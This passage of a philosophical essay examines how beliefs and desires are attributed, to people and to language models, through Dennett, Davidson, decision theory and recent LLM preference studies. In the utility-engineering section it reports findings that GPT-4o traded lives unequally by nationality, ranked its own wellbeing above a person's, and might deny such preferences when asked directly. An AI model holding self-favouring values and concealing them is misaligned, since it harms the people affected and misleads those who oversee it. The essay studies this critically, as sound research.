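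The arithmetic, which Dennett leaves out, shows why that last clause matters. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot from 900, so a sender could list nine exceptions in 90 bits. Listing 225 exceptions this way would take far longer than sending the whole picture. But the sender could instead number every possible set of 225 exceptions and send only the number of the right set:

| Dots switched | Exceptions | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to send the number of the set |
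|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | about 70 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | about 725 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | about 895 |

The sender also needs a few dozen bits to describe the bars and state the number of exceptions. That still leaves a clear saving at 25%, but none at 50%. Someone who knew only how to list exceptions one by one would find no saving at 25% and might conclude that the picture contained no pattern, which would be a mistake about the picture itself.

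Talk of belief similarly lets us leave out detail, as when we explain a purchase by a desire for coffee without describing the buyer's cells. The interpreter chooses to look for beliefs and desires, and decides how many errors to tolerate, but doesn't control whether the predictions succeed.

Dennett made the pictures by starting with a clean design and adding noise. Brons points out that Dennett's argument about belief requires the reverse order, in which people's untidy behaviour comes first and the pattern is an idealisation of it. Fodor would expect a clean design somewhere behind the behaviour, but Dennett shows that sharp bars can appear without one. He scattered dots more thickly around five places, then repeatedly chose a strip three dots high and gave all three dots the majority colour. The blurred patches gradually developed edges that no part of the process had specified. Clear-cut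 beliefs could likewise emerge from a brain that contained nothing so clear-cut, partly because people have to express themselves in separate words.

Dennett's definition allows the same data to contain more than one real pattern. He imagines that Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones doesn't. If Brown is right, Jones can dismiss his own failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Both do well in the long run, and neither can find anything in his failures that would help him improve. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact would make one of them right about Ella's real beliefs.

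No formula converts Brown's interpretation into Jones's. Davidson replied that the predictions were "something of a red herring". We can't predict anything from a list of someone's attitudes without a theory of how people act on them, and two people could draw different predictions from the same list. That is true, but Brown and Jones start from different lists. Davidson's better point is that Dennett gives no reason to rule out objective grounds for choosing between them. Dennett shows that such a stalemate is possible, but not that gathering more evidence about a real person would lead to one.

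### Three meanings of "objective"

These disputes are hard to settle partly because people use "objective" in different ways. They may mean that an attribution is true whatever any interpreter thinks, that competent interpreters would agree on it, or that it holds under every acceptable standard.

Interpretivists can accept that a belief doesn't depend on any interpreter's opinion. If nobody ever visited Nell's island, she would still be disposed to say that bats are blind and to stand in full view of them, so an interpretation that attributed that belief to her would still fit. But on an interpretivist view, those dispositions amount to a belief only by some standard of good interpretation.

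Davidson put more weight on agreement, as his argument about triangulation suggests. He argued that there is nothing further to check our shared practice against, just as there was nothing to check the metal standard in France that once defined the kilogram. But interpreters can agree because they share a prejudice. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others. Agreement counts for more when the people who agree can also predict what the subject will do.

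Invariance is easier to state exactly:

It is invariant that S believes p if and only if every acceptable interpretation of S attributes the belief that p.

The difficulty is that invariance depends on which interpretations count as acceptable. The eccentric interpreter says that Nell believes nothing exists beyond the horizon. If interpretations only have to be consistent, his is acceptable, and the claim that she believes in the mainland is not invariant. If they must also make her beliefs reasonable, his is ruled out and the claim becomes invariant, though nothing about Nell has changed. Any interpreter can increase invariance by adding requirements, so how much invariance matters depends on how good the reasons for those requirements are. We have a reason independent of our tastes to require that an interpretation predict what Nell will do, but not to require that it make her think as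 we do.

If facts about a system must be independent of every standard of interpretation, then nothing that depends on an interpreter's norms is a fact about the system, and beliefs would not be facts in this sense. But this conclusion is much weaker than it looks, because interpreters could still be wrong about a system's beliefs, and some attributions could still hold on every standard that anyone had good reason to use.

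### Who is the ideal interpreter?

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examines the idea that a subject's beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would say they were:

x believes that p if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to attribute to x the belief that p.

This would be empty if "ideal" meant "always right about beliefs", so Byrne has the interpreter start without knowing any of the subject's beliefs or desires.

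Such an account needn't make belief a matter of opinion. Byrne compares it with the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideal impartial observer would judge it good. If we model the observer on human beings as they actually are, the same things would have been good even if people had judged differently. Similarly, an interpretivist could tie belief to the standards we actually have, so that Nell's beliefs wouldn't change if our standards did. But the account can't explain what belief in general consists in, because the ideal interpreter has beliefs of her own.

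On Byrne's reading, Dennett's ideal interpreter uses the same methods as the rest of us, but has unlimited concentration and makes no mistakes. Davidson's ideal interpreter is the radical interpreter. Byrne argues that neither would discover everything a person believed. Suppose a woman walking alone in a forest notices a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it and soon forgets it. She believed that a rabbit was there, and would have said so if she had met someone hunting for one. An interpreter who knew only what she actually did couldn't tell that she had this belief. The interpreter would also need to know what she would have done in a vast number of situations that never arose, which nobody who interprets people in real life knows.

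Other cases are a problem for Dennett's interpreter in particular. A man with extraordinary senses might believe, on excellent evidence, that nobody was observing him, and stop believing it as soon as an interpreter arrived. An ordinary person might also fail to learn the subject's language, however carefully she applied her methods.

Byrne considers a more modest claim, that the ideal interpreter may miss some beliefs but is right about those she does attribute, but this fails too. If a man looks at a cup, says it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready, he seems to believe there is a cup on the table. But he may think someone is tricking him with an illusion and be playing along. To rule this out, the interpreter would again need to know what he would have done in other circumstances.

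Byrne thinks that these objections to making belief depend on an interpreter's judgement are together conclusive, but he says they leave open whether a person's dispositions fix what they believe. He doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because Lewis wasn't asking how anyone could find out what a person believes. On a view like Lewis's, the interpreter is only a way of presenting the standards. The forest case is also less of a problem with a language model. Investigators can return a model to the same starting point and try a different question each time, as in the four conversations about bats, so they can observe much of what it would have done.

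### A giant table, a man from a swamp and an adding machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

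Competent interpreters who saw only the transcripts might well agree about the machine's opinions. Its answers also contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition, because a description of its apparent opinions would be vastly shorter than the table. If the questioner could choose among a thousand remarks at each of twenty turns, the table would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations. But a representationalist will find nothing inside the machine that works like a belief. Its statement that bats can see is in one entry and the conclusions that seem to follow from it are in others, so someone could change that entry without changing the rest. The pattern exists because the programmers chose the replies, so it may be evidence of their opinions, as the dialogue in a novel can be evidence of the novelist's.

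An interpretivist who agrees with Block can let the ideal interpreter know how the machine works. Byrne allows for this when he mentions that someone might turn out to be a hollow shell controlled from Mars. He discusses a similar case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body by looking up what a typical person would do. Peacocke says the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable, and thinks the verdict should be the same if the computer were small enough to fit inside the skull. Anyone who agrees with Block or Peacocke accepts that outputs alone don't determine what a system believes. Block's example doesn't show that language models lack beliefs, since a model with a trillion weights can't store a table of 10⁶⁰ conversations.

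Davidson's Swampman, from *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), challenges the view that a system's outputs and inner workings together are enough to determine its beliefs. Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out, greets Davidson's friends and seems to go on writing his articles about radical interpretation. Davidson denied that it would mean anything by its words or have any thoughts. It couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and it had never learned the word "house" through contact with houses.

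Davidson's conclusion that Swampman has no beliefs follows from his view that the way people learn and use words helps to determine what they mean. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept. An interpreter would predict Swampman's behavior very well by attributing all of Davidson's beliefs to him, and badly by attributing none. Interpreters who met him at a party would agree about what he thought, but those who also knew his origin might not. Whether it is an invariant fact that he believes anything depends on whether an acceptable interpretation may ignore the past.

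Dennett also mentions two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about what it is computing. Both say it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Suppose, in a simpler version, that a machine gives the correct sum of any two numbers up to a total of 100, and answers "100" whenever the total is higher. One interpreter says it adds, but makes errors when the total is above 100. Another says it reports the sum or 100, whichever is smaller, and never makes errors. They will always make the same predictions, so no further output can favour either interpretation. Similarly, different combinations of belief and desire can fit a person's choices equally well.

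Dennett thinks there is no fact about which computation such a machine is performing. Davidson's rule gives a similar result, because the interpretations agree about every answer the machine gives and differ only over whether some of them are mistakes. A representationalist would look inside the machine. If one part worked out the full sum and another cut it down to 100, that would be a reason to say that the machine can add large numbers but something stops it from reporting the result. If the wiring fitted both descriptions equally well, the only remaining evidence would be what its makers built it to do.

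## Inferring beliefs and desires from choices

When Nell takes an umbrella to the barn, she may think rain is likely, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. An interpreter can't tell which from this choice alone, but might be able to from a large pattern of choices. In the twentieth century, philosophers and statisticians proved representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences fit together in certain ways, an interpreter can calculate numbers for how likely the person thinks things are (credences) and how much the person wants them (utilities).

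### Ramsey's gambles

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the first method of this kind in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility for them, and asked what their choices between gambles would reveal about their beliefs and desires.

Suppose an interpreter wants to know how likely Nell thinks rain is tomorrow. Offering her bets on rain won't help yet, because the interpreter doesn't know how much she wants the prizes. Ramsey's solution was to start with something she doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands.

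1. The interpreter checks that Nell thinks the coin is fair. Nell would rather have a goat than a lantern. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the goat on heads and the lantern on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Otherwise she would want the goat on the likelier side.
2. The interpreter uses the coin to measure utilities. She gives "nothing" a utility of 0 and the goat a utility of 1, which is as arbitrary as the choice of zero on a thermometer. Nell is indifferent between a lantern for certain and a gamble that pays a goat on heads and nothing on tails, so the lantern has a utility of 0.5. She is also indifferent between a quilt for certain and a gamble that pays a goat on heads and a lantern on tails, so the quilt has a utility of 0.75.
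3. The interpreter uses the utilities to measure Nell's credence in rain. Nell is indifferent between a quilt for certain and a gamble that pays a goat if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. If *c* is her credence in rain, then 0.75 = *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0, so *c* is 0.75.

Ramsey argued that credences measured in this way obey the axioms of probability, as long as the subject's preferences obey the axioms he set out for preferences. An interpreter who uses the method therefore can't discover that Nell has incoherent credences. If her preferences broke one of the preference axioms, the method would assign her no credences.

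### What the axioms assume

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described each option by what it would yield in every possible state of the world. He reasoned that someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on wind must think rain more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, he assumed that the subject could divide the future into possibilities as small as the interpreter needed, for example by imagining a long series of coin tosses.

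Some of Savage's assumptions are claims about the subject that could be false. Others are idealisations that nobody satisfies, but he needed them to get exact numbers.

| Assumption | What it means for Nell | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If she prefers a goat to a quilt and a quilt to a lantern, she prefers a goat to a lantern | Claim about the subject |
| Sure-thing principle | If two gambles pay the same when it rains, only what they pay when it is dry affects her choice | Claim about the subject |
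| Completeness | She can compare any two gambles, however strange | Idealisation |
| Richness | There are always enough gambles to measure her attitudes more finely | Idealisation |
| Constant value | A goat is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry | Claim about the subject that her choices can't fully test |

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged the sure-thing principle in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so by Savage's principle anyone who prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

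An interpreter can say that these people have made a mistake, or that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different and worse outcome than just getting nothing, in which case they haven't broken the principle. But if she can redescribe outcomes whenever she likes, she can make any choices look consistent. To test the subject against the axioms, she must decide in advance which differences between outcomes a reasonable person could care about.

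According to the most radical form of interpretivism, having credences and utilities just means having preferences that obey the axioms. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein thinks this is probably too strong, since human preferences may be intransitive too. A more moderate interpretivist would look for the credences and utilities that best explain most of what the subject does.

### The same choices from different credences

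Even perfectly consistent choices leave something open. Suppose the prize in a lottery is the loan of a coat for Saturday. Nell is indifferent between winning it if Saturday is wet and winning it if Saturday is dry. At least two interpretations fit:

| | Coat equally valuable in any weather | Coat three times as valuable in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of the coat if it rains | 1 | 3 |
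| Value of the coat if it is dry | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of "coat if it rains" | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |
| Expected value of "coat if it is dry" | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |

If only the coat were more valuable in the rain, the interpreter could find this out by offering a different prize. But suppose the second interpretation triples the value of every prize in the rain. A gamble that pays *x* in the rain and *y* in the dry then has these expected values:

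First interpretation: 0.5 × *u*(*x*) + 0.5 × *u*(*y*)

Second interpretation: 0.25 × 3*u*(*x*) + 0.75 × *u*(*y*) = 0.75 × *u*(*x*) + 0.75 × *u*(*y*)

The second result is always one and a half times the first, so both interpretations rank all such gambles in the same order. Savage avoided the problem by assuming that prizes keep their value whatever happens. In a 1971 letter to him, the economist Robert Aumann gave a counterexample. A man whose wife needs a dangerous operation might rather bet on her survival than on a coin landing heads, even if he thinks her survival is no more likely than heads, because money would mean little to him without her. Scoring rules, which pay people for accurate forecasts, have the same problem if people value the payment more in some circumstances than in others.

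All the interpretations predict the same choices for Nell, so her choices are invariant in the sense that Davidson cared about, but her credence in rain isn't. The interpreter needs other evidence to determine that credence. If Nell has just seen a cloudless sky, a credence of 0.25 is more reasonable than 0.5. But choosing 0.25 for that reason relies on a judgment about what she ought to believe, which the representation theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

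### Preferring a sentence to be true

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced gambles with preferences between propositions. On his theory, Nell prefers rain to dry weather if she would rather learn that it will rain. The value she gives a piece of news is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each would be given the news. Suppose rain with wind has a value of 0 for her and rain without wind a value of 4. If she gives rain itself a value of 3, she must think there is a 25% chance that rain would come with wind.

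Jeffrey's subjects don't have to consider bizarre gambles, but their preferences usually determine their credences less exactly than Savage's do. Suppose rain has a value of 1 for Nell, dry weather has a value of −1, and her credence in each is 0.5. Her preferences would be the same if her credence in rain were 0.25 and the values were 2 for rain and −⅔ for dry weather. More generally, if no proposition has a value outside the range from −1 to 1, and her prospects as a whole have a value of 0, an interpreter can replace every value *v* and credence *c* like this:

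new value = *v* / (1 − *v*/2)

new credence = *c* × (1 − *v*/2)

This never changes which of two propositions she prefers. Her preferences fix her credences completely only if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her.

Jeffrey's interpreter still has to know what the subject understands by "rain". Davidson removed this requirement in *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980). His interpreter begins with evidence about which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. She might learn that Kurt would prefer "Es regnet" to be true rather than "Es schneit", without knowing what either sentence means.

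She then looks for logical words. In Jeffrey's theory, if a sentence is good news, its negation is bad news. An expression that always turns good news into bad news and vice versa could therefore mean "not". Davidson worked with a single connective meaning "not both", from which logicians can construct "not", "and" and "or". Once the interpreter has found it, she can use Jeffrey's method to calculate how strongly Kurt believes each sentence and how much he wants it to be true. She still doesn't know what the sentences are about, so she watches what changes his credences. If he becomes much more confident of "Es regnet" whenever it starts to rain, she concludes that the sentence means that it is raining.

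Davidson's earlier work assumed that the interpreter could tell which sentences a speaker held true. Here the interpreter works that out too, but she relies on charity just as much. She assumes that Kurt's preferences obey Jeffrey's axioms and that his beliefs respond to the things she would notice herself. Jeffrey's theory also doesn't determine a unique set of credences, so the same preferences could fit a credence in rain of 0.5 or 0.25. That difference matters more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, at least to someone who wants to know whether Kurt expects rain.

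### Rewards and planners

All these methods assume that the subject chooses whatever has the highest expected value. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that an interpreter who changes this rule can explain the same preferences with "credences" that break the probability axioms. The interpreter must therefore also work out or assume the subject's decision rule.

Computer scientists have run into this problem in trying to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They call the behaviour itself a policy, meaning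 what the person would do in every possible situation:

planner(reward function) = policy

Even if an observer already knows a person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, and so would learn nothing from watching for longer, any reward function fits that policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that would produce the same policy whatever the reward.

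Nell hangs a lamp over her hay to keep the bats off. Here are some ways to split her behaviour into a reward and a planner:

| What Nell wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Clean hay | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing: every action has a reward of 0 | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the worst action |
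| Dirty hay | She makes every sensible choice in reverse |

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a split's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every split must contain enough information to reproduce Nell's policy, and the three in the middle of the table contain almost nothing else. The sensible split must also record which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The absurd splits therefore tend to be simpler. Simplicity also can't distinguish the clean-hay split from the dirty-hay split, since they differ by only a couple of minus signs.

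The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible split was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds for languages in which converting one split into another takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't prove that the sensible split is more complicated, but they have good reasons to think so. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of the error for each product. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied choices like Allais's, their subjects disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

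One objection is that people routinely work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that human observers must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Anyone who sees Nell's lamp will assume she wants clean hay, because people generally do. Grandy's principle of humanity and Lewis's requirement of shared basic values are assumptions of the same kind. They are reasonable when the observer and the subject are both human, but less clearly so when the subject is a language model.

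Another reply is that an observer could look at more than behaviour. If part of Nell's brain tracked how clean the hay was and guided what she did about it, that would count against saying that she wanted nothing. This reply suits representationalists, though they would still need a theory of what makes a brain state a desire. One could also try to treat human biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced with limited brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured, which people clearly don't.

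In practice, researchers usually assume a planner that is almost rational. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that picks better options more often than worse ones, but occasionally picks at random. The assumption is sensible, but researchers who make it have decided in advance that a model's unexpected choices are mistakes rather than evidence of its preferences.

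### Utilities for language models

The best-known attempt to measure a language model's desires from its choices relied on a similar assumption. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". These answers are close to Davidson's evidence about which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, except that the researchers took the meanings of the sentences for granted.

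They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ around it:

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the gap between the two outcomes' utilities into a probability. If the average utilities are 1 apart and each variance σ² is 0.5, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

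The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense".

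Some of these values were disturbing. The researchers fitted curves showing how GPT-4o's utility grew with the number of lives saved in each country, and used them to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers found these rates only by combining many choices, and they noted that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

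The researchers had to interpret even the simple choices. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. Taken literally, its answers mean it preferred each option to the other. The researchers counted this as indifference, with good reason. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when they raised it to $10,000 and the car when they lowered the money to $1,000. Across many models, the utilities also predicted new choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders. But averaging treats every answer that depends on the order as indifference, including any that come from confusion. An interpreter following Davidson's principle of coherence would do the same, and this makes the models look more consistent than their individual answers are.

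### Rewording, reordering and a neutral option

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed the same when the wording and presentation of the questions changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities changed little.

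Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries and let it answer "No preference". It chose that answer every time. When they removed the option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The forced choice may have created a preference where there was none, or GPT-4o may have had slight preferences that its training had taught it not to express. To choose between these explanations, we must decide which kind of answer shows what a model really wants. A similar problem arises with the model that denied bats were blind and then wrote that they were.

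Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found cycles that rewording and reordering don't explain. They asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies of this general kind remained in all the models when the researchers looked only at answers to a single wording in a single order.

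Their statistical test assumed that every outcome's utility was equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues allowed some outcomes to be noisier than others, which might account for some of the failures, but their formula can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, however much noise it includes.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may answer as if it were picking at random from several rankings, each of them consistent. This assumption often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. In the runaway-car cases, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required the equivalent of nearly five. Some of this variety may reflect uncertainty about facts rather than competing values, since OLMo 3 7B's answers required almost five rankings even for the sizes of cities, which have only one right order.

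Another test is whether a preference holds up when the preferred outcome is improved. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should like an improved version at least as much. When the models compared the seven versions directly, they put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with the same outside alternative, their preferences followed the full order in only 59.5% of cases on average. The test is strict because a single dip counts as failure, and in most cases preference did rise overall with desirability. Still, an interpreter who knew only the fitted utilities would often have got the finer comparisons wrong.

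On most accounts, a desire should also affect what a system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports and to translate passages, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

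A system that always did its best would show no difference either, whatever it wanted. But Zhou and Ackerman found that urging the models to try hard produced the better piece of work 76.8% of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. Some outcomes evidently affect how the models write, but we can't tell which from the fitted rankings. Lewis wanted one set of desires to make sense of everything a subject does, so an interpreter following him would have little reason to accept these utilities as what the models want.

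### Are language models bound to be exploitable?

The cycles may have a deeper cause. Goldstein argues that any system that chooses words by their probability will be incoherent, however large it is. In one of his examples, a model is unsure how likely two incompatible events are. Suppose they are a red boat and a blue boat winning the same race, and the model divides its probability between three opinions:

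| Probability of giving this opinion | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, and we ask each question in a new conversation, its answers will be 30% for red, 40% for blue and 30% for either. It will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if red wins and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if blue wins, and it will sell for $30 a ticket worth $100 if either wins. It will lose $40 whoever wins the race. A person with the same uncertainty could average the opinions and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, the first two of which add up to the third.

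Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives the ranking A > B > C a probability of 0.4, and the rankings B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A a probability of 0.2 each. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange and bring it back to the option it started with. Chawla and colleagues fitted this kind of mixture to real models.

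Goldstein doesn't think we can dismiss such inconsistencies as noise in a system that is basically pursuing its desires, because the token probabilities explain them better. A follower of Dennett could reply that neurons explain human mistakes in more detail than beliefs do, yet people still have beliefs.

The argument also depends on conditions that a model may not meet. If one opinion has a probability above 0.5 and the model always gives its most probable answer, all its answers will follow that opinion and be coherent. A model can also take its earlier answers into account within a single conversation. Goldstein accepts this, and suggests that the conversation might be a better candidate for having beliefs than the model.

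Models with further training are a harder case for him. He correctly points out that they still choose words by probability. He expects them to stay uncertain because they learn to predict varied human text and because training discourages extreme predictions. But developers who train a model to give correct answers, or answers that people approve of, can push almost all the probability onto one answer. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could also work out the averages, as a person would. This may partly explain why the probabilities in Potash's tests of recent models added up to almost exactly 1.

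Ajayi and colleagues' results also suggest that training makes a large difference. GLM-4.5 kept to the full order in 10.1% of cases after pretraining alone and in 79.5% after further training, although the researchers scored the two versions differently. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 did better when allowed to reason first, but the larger models did not reliably do better than the smaller ones. No model scored much above 80%. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their test as a reward in training. An interpreter who later found coherent preferences in a model rewarded this way could be describing it correctly, even though its developers had trained it to meet the interpreter's standard.

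## What a language model's outputs are evidence of

Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences a speaker holds true. Someone interpreting a language model has only the sentences it produces, and a model can produce a sentence without holding it true. If a model writes that bats are blind, it may be asserting this, playing a role, or giving one of several answers it was about equally likely to give. The interpreter has to decide which before using the sentence as evidence of a belief.

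People also recite lines and change their answers, but they usually have an ordinary way of talking that we can compare with their performances. If an actor says on stage that it is raining, we can ask him after the play whether it really is. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has any such ordinary way of talking.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model can play characters who have beliefs but has none of its own. A developer can turn a network that has only learned to continue text into a chatbot by putting a short script before each conversation, which describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The network then writes what such a character would probably say next. If the conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, it may continue in the voice of a rejected lover.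 On their view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered its real opinions, because the network is still playing a character.

Shanahan and colleagues apply this to mistakes as well. Suppose a network's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it says that France are the champions. We would normally call this a sincere mistake, but they say the network is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. Both descriptions lead us to expect the same answer to the next question about football, so an interpretivist may wonder what the role-play description adds.

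Shanahan and colleagues' best evidence comes from the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object may not choose one, and may just give answers consistent with its earlier ones. To check, the player can ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that fits all the same answers. The researchers think that a range of characters remains possible in the same way. The conversation about bats might be consistent with one character who knows that bats can see and another who doesn't, and which of them answered would depend on sampling.

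The paper is about networks that developers have not yet trained on answers people prefer. According to its footnotes, a chatbot with a private notebook could write down an object at the start. Many models now write notes before they answer, so they can keep to one object if they can still read those notes on later turns. Further training also seems to give a model something that persists across roles. When Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play a historical figure, its statements changed but the probe readings barely did.

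Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that readers were wrong to take his earlier work as flatly rejecting the idea that these systems have beliefs. He thinks belief is bound up with behaviour, and a bare network doesn't behave, since it only computes probabilities. Once a program samples words from those probabilities and takes turns with a user, the resulting system does something, and talk of belief becomes more appropriate. An interpreter must therefore specify which system is supposed to have the beliefs.

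### The network, the character or the conversation

The main things a language model's outputs could be evidence about are the network, the character that its developers trained it to play, and the single conversation. Chalmers chooses something close to the conversation, and *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) sets out his reasoning. A network is a list of numbers and can't reply to anyone until a computer runs it. But we aren't talking to the computer, because it serves many users at once and a conversation can move from one machine to another. The company can also switch to a different network halfway through a conversation. A thread continues through these changes. It is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which is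 real and lasts while we shop, even though no single machine has to hold it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion that users seem to talk to is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a written record in common. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that Birch is looking for the character in the wrong place and that it exists in the exchange between user and network, much as several men in *The Princess Bride* can be the Dread Pirate Roberts in turn.

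Keeling and Street argue that users don't just imagine these characters. They contrast them with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men could not check their opinions about what Wilson was thinking. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

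A game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen is a harder comparison. We can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's desires, or just as well by supposing that Roberta wants to play her convincingly. The second explanation also covers what happens when Roberta stops to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that we don't need to count the Queen as an extra mind. They think a chatbot's character is different because nobody like Roberta is playing it. In support, they cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that, outside conversations, trained models behave much like networks that only continue text.

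Their argument would be weaker if a network had preferences that appeared in every role, as Roberta's sense of humour might. Congdon mentions the Claude models' support for animal welfare as a possible example, though he thinks such preferences are rare. He also points out that a user can tell a chatbot to play a villain, which will reverse many of its apparent opinions within the same thread. A thread can therefore contain more than one character. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary.

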